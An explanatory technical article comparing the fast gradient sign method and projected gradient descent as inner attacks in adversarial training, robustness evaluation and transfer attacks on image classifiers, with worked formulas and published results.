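# Projected gradient descent versus the fast gradient sign method: how the strength of the inner attack shapes results

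## What an inner attack is and where it is used

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, a person sees no difference between a photograph and its altered copy, but a classifier that labels the original correctly mislabels the copy. Battista Biggio and colleagues described such attacks in 2013 as a security problem for support vector machines and neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example", as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

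Such inputs seldom turn up by chance, so random testing is a poor way to find them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A search that follows the model's gradients does far better, and many machine-learning procedures now include one. An inner attack is a search of this kind, run inside a training, testing or data-generation procedure to find a small input change that raises the model's loss. It may take one gradient step, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or many, as in projected gradient descent (PGD).

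### Loss, gradient and allowed region

The CIFAR-10 dataset contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The label y is the correct class. A classifier network with weights θ turns x into ten probabilities, and the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The network always classifies the image correctly if the loss is below 0.69, because the correct class then has more than half the probability, and always misclassifies it if the loss is above 2.30, because the correct class then has less than a tenth. Between those values, the result depends on how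 the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. The same calculation also yields the gradient with respect to the input image, which is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss.

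The image may not move far. Write δ for the change, so that the altered image is x + δ. The most common rule limits the largest change to any single coordinate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The points that satisfy the rule form a maximum-norm ball of radius ε, which is a cube centred on x, excluding any points with values outside the 0-to-1 scale. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value go up or down by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The limit applies to each value separately, so the search can shift all 3,072 at once, and many tiny shifts in well-chosen directions add up to a large change in the output.

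People choose the radius so that the true label stays the same throughout the region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that with a radius above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could handle. The cube is also a convention that real attackers have no reason to follow, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of limit a poor match for real threats. They still defend it as a test case because it is precise and because a model that fails inside the cube will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

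### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unchanged inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. Mądry and colleagues put this in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

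In the formula, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to one image can produce while the weights are fixed. The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average of that highest loss over images and labels from the data distribution 𝒟. The outer minimum selects the weights that make this average as low as possible. If the average came down almost to zero, no allowed change would fool the model, whichever algorithm an attacker used to look for one. The formulation is appealing because it aims to protect against every change in the allowed region, whereas earlier defences targeted particular attacks.

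In practice, training alternates between the two problems. The program takes a batch of images, runs the inner attack on each against the current weights, and uses the altered images for one weight update. Each update changes which alterations raise the loss most, so the program must run the attack again for the next batch. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, because the gradient at that maximum is then a valid direction for lowering the outer objective. A real network meets neither condition, since its loss has kinks and the program only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

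Each step of the inner attack requires a new gradient with respect to the input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all the extra computation in adversarial training to these gradients. Taking fewer steps is tempting because it reduces that computation.

### Why nobody computes the inner maximum exactly

The inner maximum has a simple formula for a two-class linear classifier, but not for a deep network. A deep network's loss can have many separate peaks over the allowed region, and climbing to the top of one gives no indication that another is higher.

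An exact method exists in principle. Most networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, which is easy to maximise. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns, and although most never occur inside a small cube, an exact method has to rule them out somehow. Guy Katz and colleagues proved the exact question NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm answers every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a matching hardness result even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

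Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved under a standard assumption of complexity theory that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make the network easy to verify exactly. These theorems concern the worst networks anyone could construct, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

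For trained networks, the practical evidence comes from verifiers, programs that try to prove that no allowed change alters the label. They compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest image classifier in that year's round has 138 million parameters, though some of the problems involving it let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers in the same round have about 70,000 parameters. Their proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, set the radius at 1/255 and allowed 100 seconds per image. That would be too slow for adversarial training. Thirty passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 require 1.5 million inner maxima, which would take nearly five years to compute one after another at 100 seconds each.

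So every practical method approximates, and it can do so from either side. An attack returns one particular allowed change, and the loss there can never exceed the true maximum. A certified bound overshoots instead. Interval bound propagation, the simplest kind, carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit through the network, layer by layer, and reads off a loss that no allowed input can exceed. The true worst case lies between the two:

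$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{certified}}$$

Adversarial training reduces the lower bound on the true maximum, which may leave the maximum itself unchanged. Reducing the upper bound would bring the true maximum down too.

### Training data, measurement and raw material

The min-max formula describes the use of an inner attack to make training data. Mądry and colleagues used PGD with seven steps for CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, their larger network labelled 95.2% of unchanged test images correctly and 3.5% of images under a PGD attack. After training on PGD examples, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Training on an attack that is too weak is a problem because the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training lowers the attack's loss, either by making the model robust or by making it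 hard to search. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack reaches the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Training on a weak attack can widen this gap even when the training loss is very low.

When the attack is used for measurement, the model's weights stay fixed and the attack runs on test images to estimate how often the model can go wrong. A weak attack doesn't change the model, but it makes the model look more robust than it is.

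Other methods use adversarial examples to improve robustness only indirectly, or to achieve something beyond robustness. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a student network to copy a robust teacher. They attack the student's input and train the student to reproduce, on the altered image, the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean one. To see what the attack contributed, they ran a comparison on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 without their certified-training component. The teacher had 42.48% accuracy under attack. A student that copied it on clean images alone had 0.52%, and a student that copied it on attacked images had 41.64%, so nearly all the student's robustness came from the adversarial examples. The same paper describes SABR, a certified-training method that uses an attack to find an adversarial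 point and then computes interval bounds over a small box around it, which loses less precision than bounding the whole region.

In the verification competition, the proposers of the transformer benchmark wanted images on which a proof of robustness might succeed. They ran PGD with 100 steps from 1,000 starting points and discarded every image for which it found an adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues report that this removed most of the images with adversarial examples, since even 1,000 restarts could not guarantee finding them all.

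### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Anyone can check a successful attack by comparing the altered image with the original once, to confirm that it lies within the radius, and running the model on it once, to confirm that the label is wrong. The competition's scoring relies on this check. When two verifiers give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the model on it. Since 2026 they have allowed no rounding tolerance on the input limits, because an image slightly outside the region does not disprove robustness within it.

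A failed attack does not prove that the region contains no adversarial example. The search may have stopped too soon, started in a bad place or followed a gradient that did not lead to one, and the result would look the same. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal" because establishing it would require showing that *no* attack works. Failure can still count as evidence of robustness, in proportion to how likely the search was to find an adversarial example if one existed.

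The two standard measures inherit this lopsidedness. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the model labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly at the original point and at every other point of the allowed region, so an image that the model gets wrong from the start counts as a failure. Since nobody can try every point, published robust accuracy is the share that survives a named attack. Suppose that a model faces 1,000 test images:

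| Test | Images still correct | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 90% clean accuracy |
| One-step attack | 600 | 60% measured robust accuracy |
| Multi-step attack, several starts | 480 | 48% measured robust accuracy |
| Perfect search (not available in practice) | 450 | 45% true robust accuracy |

Every image that an attack breaks is a real failure, so no attack can push measured robust accuracy below the true value of 45%. A weak attack misses some failures and leaves the measurement too high. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). Evaluators can also pool several attacks and count an image as lost if any of them breaks it, which gives a still tighter upper bound.

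Published results follow the same pattern. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists their model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no hand tuning. There, an undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top entry has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 98 defended models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack. A model's score can fall further under an attack adapted to it. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but only 73.10% under an attack that took account of its unusual component.

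An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof. Melis and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 student keeps 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, and a verifier proves 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy on those images is known to within one percentage point. The student's adversarially trained teacher scores higher on the ordinary measures, with 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within the limit of 1,000 seconds, so there is no useful lower bound for the teacher.

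## Computing the two attacks and comparing what they find

FGSM computes one gradient at the original image and takes a single step of full size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as a fast alternative to the expensive optimisation that earlier researchers had used. Its update rule is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

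The sign function turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0, so the attack uses only the slope's direction, not its steepness. Every colour value with a non-zero slope moves up or down by the whole radius. The program then clips the result to the 0-to-1 scale.

PGD takes smaller steps, of size α, and computes a fresh gradient for each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

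Here Π stands for the return to the allowed region. Written out line by line, the algorithm is:

1. Random start: add an independent random number between −ε and ε to each colour value of the original image, and clip the result to the 0-to-1 scale.
2. Gradient: run the network forward on the current image to get the loss, then backward to get the slopes.
3. Signed step: move each colour value by α in the direction of its slope.
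4. Projection: if a colour value now differs from its original by more than ε, set it to the nearest value that does not.
5. Clipping: set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
6. Go back to line 2 until the run has taken k steps.
7. Restarts: repeat the whole run from new random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

Suppose the radius is 8/255 and a colour value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale. If a step of 2 takes it from 107 to 109, the projection moves it back to 108. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, where the scale ends.

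The attack increases the loss, but Mądry and colleagues call it "descent" because they treat it as descent on the negative of the loss. They use signed steps because the step size is easier to choose when each value moves by α regardless of the gradient's size. In 100-step runs they set α to 2.5ε/100, so each value can move up to 2.5ε in total. The cube is 2ε wide, so a run can reach the boundary from any starting point and still have steps left to move along it.

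### The basic iterative method and the cost of each attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) described a multi-step version of FGSM in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, before PGD became standard. They called it the basic iterative method, and later papers often call it I-FGSM. It uses the same signed steps and clipping as PGD but starts at the unaltered image. They changed each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0-to-255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at radius 8 and 20 at radius 16.

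The basic iterative method always starts at the same point, so running it again gives the same result. PGD starts at a random point, which makes restarts worthwhile because a later run can reach a higher loss. A random start helps a one-step attack much less. When Mądry and colleagues added a small random change to the input before the FGSM step, accuracy on their larger ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 32.7% to 25.1%, but accuracy on the PGD-trained version rose from 56.1% to 60.3%.

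The natural unit for measuring the compute each attack needs is one forward-backward pass through the network. FGSM needs one pass per image, PGD-k needs k, and PGD-k run from r starting points needs r × k, plus a forward pass at the end of each run to check the result. In training, the weight update takes another pass, so each batch takes one pass in ordinary training, two with FGSM and eight with PGD-7. The steps of a run must be computed in sequence because each gradient depends on the image from the previous step. Restarts can run in parallel if the hardware has enough capacity.

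Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, give an idea of what the extra passes buy. Their PGD-trained network has 98.8% clean accuracy, and the radius is 0.3:

| Attack | Forward-backward passes per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD-40, one run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD-100, one run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD-40, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
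| PGD-100, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

FGSM, which uses a single pass, lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, while the most compute-intensive attack, which uses 2,000 passes, lowers it by 9.5. FGSM therefore finds only about a third as many failures.

### Why one step is enough for a linear loss

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating the loss as linear near the image. Write g for the gradient at the original image. The approximation is then

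$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

If this were exact, the inner maximum would split into a separate problem for each coordinate, because the limit on one δᵢ does not depend on the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. FGSM makes exactly this choice in every coordinate, so it finds the true maximum of a linear loss:

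$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i\Big) = L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

For an input with three coordinates, a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and a radius of 0.1, FGSM changes the input by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). This raises the loss by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, the most that any allowed change can achieve. A step along the gradient itself, scaled down until no coordinate changes by more than 0.1, would be (0.1, −0.05, 0.025). It would raise the loss by only 0.2625, because it changes two of the coordinates by less than the radius allows.

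In an image, the gain in loss adds up over thousands of coordinates. Suppose the loss is linear and its slope has size 0.01 in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. At radius 8/255, FGSM would raise the loss by about 0.96. A change of the same size with random signs would typically move the loss by about 0.02, and would lower it as often as raise it.

This argument also holds for logistic regression, whose loss is a curved function of a linear score. The loss always falls as the score for the correct class rises, so the change that lowers the score most also raises the loss most, and FGSM is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on unchanged digits and 99% on FGSM examples at radius 0.25. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that the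 more elaborate attacks developed for deep learning do not improve on FGSM for linear models, since one step already solves the inner problem. PGD would compute the same signs at every step and end at the same corner of the cube.

### What happens when the loss curves

In a deep network the slopes change from point to point, and the signs at the original image may be wrong further out. One coordinate is enough to show the effect. Let d be the change to the input, let the radius be 0.3, and let the loss be

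$$L(d) = d - 5d^2$$

At the clean input, the loss is 0 and its slope is 1. Because the slope is positive, FGSM moves to d = 0.3, where the loss is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, lower than at the clean input. PGD, started at the clean input for simplicity, takes steps of 0.05. The slope is 1 at d = 0, 0.5 at d = 0.05 and 0 at d = 0.1, so PGD stops at d = 0.1, where the loss reaches its maximum of 0.05.

Taking many steps does not help PGD if each one is too long. With α = 0.3, PGD would jump from d = 0 to d = 0.3, where the slope is −2, then jump back to 0 and repeat the cycle forever. PGD also needs enough steps to reach the peak. From a random start at d = −0.3, steps of 0.05 take eight moves. If ε is 0.1 or less, the loss rises all the way to the edge, so FGSM lands on the maximum.

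Local linearity is the degree to which the loss behaves like a linear function throughout the allowed region. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure departures from it by the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\Big|L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - L(\theta,x,y) - \sum_i g_i\delta_i\Big|$$

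A small γ means that the loss is nearly linear. In the three-coordinate case above, γ is 0. In the curved case, the gap is 5d², which reaches 0.45 at the edge of the region, where the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.3 but the loss falls by 0.15. The gap grows with the square of the radius, so at a radius of 0.03 it would be 0.0045.

The measure also limits how far FGSM can fall short. By definition, no allowed point has a loss more than γ above the best linear prediction, and the FGSM point has a loss no more than γ below it. Ignoring the clipping to valid pixels, FGSM therefore comes within 2γ of the true maximum. This guarantee is useful only when γ is small.

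Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for networks they had trained on PGD examples with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. It was on the order of 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more. A γ of 10 gives FGSM no useful guarantee, because a loss above 2.30 already guarantees an error on CIFAR-10. They estimated γ with a 50-step search, which can only underestimate it.

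*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares an ordinarily trained classifier with one trained on three-step PGD examples, both on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its test averages the departure from linearity over random changes instead of taking the worst one. Over 10,000 images, the typical value was nearly 200 times smaller for the robust model. A one-step attack should therefore come closest to matching a many-step attack on models that are already robust, and do worst on ordinary models and on models that weak training has made highly curved.

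Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and took the success of FGSM as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this assumption directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the method computes the exact boundaries between pieces along a straight line through the input space. The original image and its FGSM example lay on different pieces, with significantly more boundaries between them than along a random direction of the same kind. This rules out strict linearity between the two. It is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, since the network's slope may change only slightly at each boundary. Even so, it means that FGSM's success alone cannot establish that a network is close to linear.

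Raising the radius shows the problem on a real network. A larger cube contains every smaller one, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a standard image classifier. A radius of 2/255 halved its accuracy, which then stayed about the same up to a radius of 32/255. Accuracy approached zero only near 128/255, where the noise makes the pictures unrecognisable to people too. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every radius below 48/255.

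### Many peaks of similar height

PGD follows the curve of the loss, but it could still stop at a local maximum below the highest loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the PGD-trained ones. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps.

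The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as expected for two random points in the cube, and the changes they made to the image were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of these peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the region around an image contains many separate adversarial examples of about the same strength, and a single PGD run usually finds one about as strong as the others.

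Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that PGD is close to the best that any attack can do with gradients alone. The evidence supports this for the networks they tested. They acknowledge that it can't rule out an isolated, higher peak in the loss. Even 100,000 starting points sample almost none of a cube with 3,072 dimensions. The conclusion also may not hold for a network whose gradients point the search in the wrong direction.

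FGSM, by contrast, has one output for each image and set of weights. Apart from clipping and zero slopes, this output is always a corner of the cube, and of all allowed changes it agrees most with the gradient at the original image. Some of the adversarial changes that PGD found disagree with that gradient overall, so FGSM could not have found them. Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss between the original image and each kind of adversarial example. FGSM follows the locally best direction and sometimes raised the loss faster at first, but PGD always reached a higher loss by the edge of the region. FGSM's narrow range of outputs also matters in training, because a network can learn to recognise such a regular pattern, an effect known as label leaking.

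Iterative attacks make finer changes and do not always use the full radius, so their examples are more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs. At radius 16/255, this process undid 12.5% of the successful FGSM examples, 40.4% of those from the basic iterative method and 72.2% of those from the iterative least-likely-class method. The last attack also takes small steps, but it pushes the image towards the class that the network considers least probable. Each figure is rough because it comes from about a hundred pictures, but the three attacks ranked in the same order at radii of 4/255 and 8/255.

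### Strength against one model and transfer to another

An attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target model can make adversarial examples on a different model, the source, and hope that they transfer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared attacks in this way at radius 16/255. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and two Inception v3 networks that differed in their random initial weights and in the order of the training examples:

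| Attack | Error on the source model | Transfer rate | Error on the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The transfer rate is the share of attacked pictures that the target model gets wrong, among those that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The attacks rank in the opposite order on this measure, and the one that fools the source model every time transfers to the target about one time in eight.

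The reversal is real, but these figures exaggerate the difference between taking one step and taking many. The least-likely-class attack differs from FGSM in its goal as well as in its number of steps. FGSM and the basic iterative method share a goal, and their transfer rates are 56% and 46%. If the attacker sends every altered picture, including the ones that failed on the source, the target's error rates are 52% and 51%. The least-likely-class figure of 32% is only about 10 points above such a network's error rate on unchanged pictures, which is about 22%. FGSM has a clearer lead on a stricter count, which includes only pictures that pushed the correct class out of the target's top five guesses. This happened for 28% of FGSM pictures and 17% of basic iterative ones.

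Kurakin and colleagues suggest that stronger, iterative attacks may transfer less because they overfit to the parameters of the source network. Two networks trained on the same data learn similar boundaries between classes, so a direction that raises the loss of one tends to raise the loss of the other. But the boundaries differ, and each later step of an iterative attack follows the source network's gradient from a point that already depends on that network's details. Dong, Liao and colleagues add, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, that FGSM "underfits" because it relies on a linear approximation that fails at large radii. In their ImageNet tests, the success of I-FGSM against other models fell steadily as they raised the number of steps from one to ten.

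They draw an analogy with training, in which the adversarial example corresponds to the model and the attacked networks correspond to the data. More data should reduce overfitting, so they attacked three networks at once and tested the result on a fourth. With Inception v3 as the fourth, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of pictures and I-FGSM on 72.1%. I-FGSM also succeeded more often when each of the other three networks was the fourth. This is good evidence for the overfitting account, since the extra steps helped transfer once the attack could no longer exploit the quirks of a single network.

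The size of the changes may explain part of the effect. FGSM moves every coordinate by the full radius, while an iterative attack may move a coordinate up and then down again, and finish short of the limit. Dong and colleagues mention size as a possible reason for differences in transfer.

Figures from malware detection allow a rough check. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on a small neural network and tried them on a random forest, which classifies by the votes of many decision trees. FGSM had a higher success rate than ten-step PGD at all eight radii and peaked at 52.9%, against 45.2% for PGD. But the PGD changes were on average 21% smaller in Euclidean length. At radius 0.10, PGD's success rate was 36.2% and FGSM's was 45.4%. PGD's changes at that radius are about as long as FGSM's at radius 0.078, and FGSM's success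 rate at 0.075 was only 38.9%, so most of the gap disappears when the changes are of similar length. A larger gap remains at the largest radius, 0.20, where PGD's changes are about as long as FGSM's at 0.154, but PGD's success rate was 45.2% against roughly 52.9% for FGSM at that length. Size therefore seems to explain only some of FGSM's advantage. The setting is narrow, with 30 numerical features per file and a source network that was only 74% accurate.

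Mądry and colleagues found that PGD examples transferred better than FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Between two ordinarily trained copies of their larger network, FGSM examples left 21.3% accuracy and seven-step PGD examples left 0.0%. Their PGD took steps of 2/255, or 1.75ε in total, so most coordinates could reach the limit even after a reversal. Dong and colleagues, who found that one-step examples transferred better, used ten steps of ε/10, which reach the limit only if every step points the same way. That may be one reason for the disagreement, but the datasets and networks also differ, and neither experiment separates these causes. Between two PGD-trained copies, the FGSM and PGD examples left similar accuracy, 67.0% and 64.2%, as expected where the loss is close to linear.

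### Momentum and later transfer attacks

Dong and colleagues looked for a way to keep the strength of many steps without losing transfer. Their method, MI-FGSM, steps along a running total of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute slopes gives every gradient the same weight in the total. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. At 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at 1, which worked best, it adds up all gradients so far. A slope that appears at one point and vanishes at the next has little influence on the total, so successive steps point in more similar directions. Each step still takes one forward-backward pass. When computed on Inception v3, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM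 both fooled that network on 100% of pictures. Against Inception v4, a related network, I-FGSM succeeded on 22.8%, FGSM on 28.2% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%.

Later methods have widened that lead. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested many of them under the same conditions: 1,000 pictures, radius 16/255, ten steps for the iterative attacks, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the source. The right-hand column shows their results averaged over the seven other undefended models (three convolutional networks and four vision transformers).

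| Attack | Success on the source | Average success on seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| RAP | 99.9% | 58.4% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 71.7% |

VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient with gradients from random points nearby. RAP searches for points where the loss stays high even after a further change chosen to lower it, which helps it avoid narrow peaks that only the source network has. Both designs fit the overfitting explanation, and both need extra gradients at each step. All of the newer attacks in the table still succeed almost every time on the source network, so the tradeoff between strength and transfer that Kurakin and colleagues observed is a property of plain signed steps, not of multi-step attacks in general.

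*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that the best number of steps for transfer differs from attack to attack, and that VMI-FGSM keeps improving as the number rises. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) proposes shrinking the step size as the attack goes on, which improved transfer from both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The gains were smaller for attacks whose momentum was already stable.

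## Training against one-step and multi-step attacks

One-step and multi-step training both attack a batch of images and then update the weights on the altered images. They differ only in the inner attack, so an experiment that changes nothing else measures the effect of the attack's strength. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, made this comparison with ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD at radius 8/255, the network trained on PGD examples kept 44.4% accuracy and the one trained on FGSM examples kept 9.1%. Under a PGD attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change, which neither training run had used, the PGD-trained network kept 71.0% and the FGSM-trained network kept 35.3%.

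### Danskin's theorem and the outer step

The weight update should lower the worst-case loss, so it needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. This looks difficult because the worst change to an image itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, removes the difficulty under certain conditions. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the allowed region around one image. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change δ* reaches the maximum, then

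$$\nabla_\theta\, \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

A small change in the weights may shift δ* slightly, but δ* already maximizes the loss among the allowed perturbations, so the shift adds almost nothing to the loss. The program can therefore treat the attacked image as fixed and compute the gradient as usual.

The theorem requires the true maximiser, and using another point instead can move the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose a model has one weight θ, currently 0, and only two changes to the image matter. Change A gives a loss of 1 − θ and change B gives 2 + θ. B is the worst case, so training should reduce θ. If the attack finds only A, the gradient is −1 and the update raises θ, say to 0.1. The loss at A, which the training log would record, falls from 1 to 0.9, while the worst-case loss rises from 2 to 2.1.

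PGD does not reliably find the global maximum either. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is still the maximum of some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example. This guarantee is much weaker, and it is useful mainly because the local maxima that PGD finds have similar loss values. FGSM may not provide even this guarantee, because its examples need not be local maxima.

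*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* offers a way to check this. That 2021 paper measures how much further the loss could rise within the allowed region if the slopes at the attacked image stayed constant. With g now standing for the gradient at x + δ, and ignoring the limits on valid pixels, the measure is

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i g_i(\delta'_i - \delta_i) = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| - \sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

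When c is 0, no small allowed move would raise the loss, to a first approximation, though there may be a higher peak elsewhere. For the one-coordinate loss d − 5d² with radius 0.3, FGSM ends at d = 0.3, where the slope is −2 and c is 1.2. PGD ends at d = 0.1, where the slope and c are both 0.

Even an exact maximiser is not always enough. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives a short counterexample:

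$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{-1 \le \delta \le 1} \theta\delta = |\theta|$$

At θ = 0, every δ maximises the loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. When several values of δ maximise the loss, a step that lowers the loss at one may raise it at another. The full theorem therefore takes the largest slope over all the maximisers.

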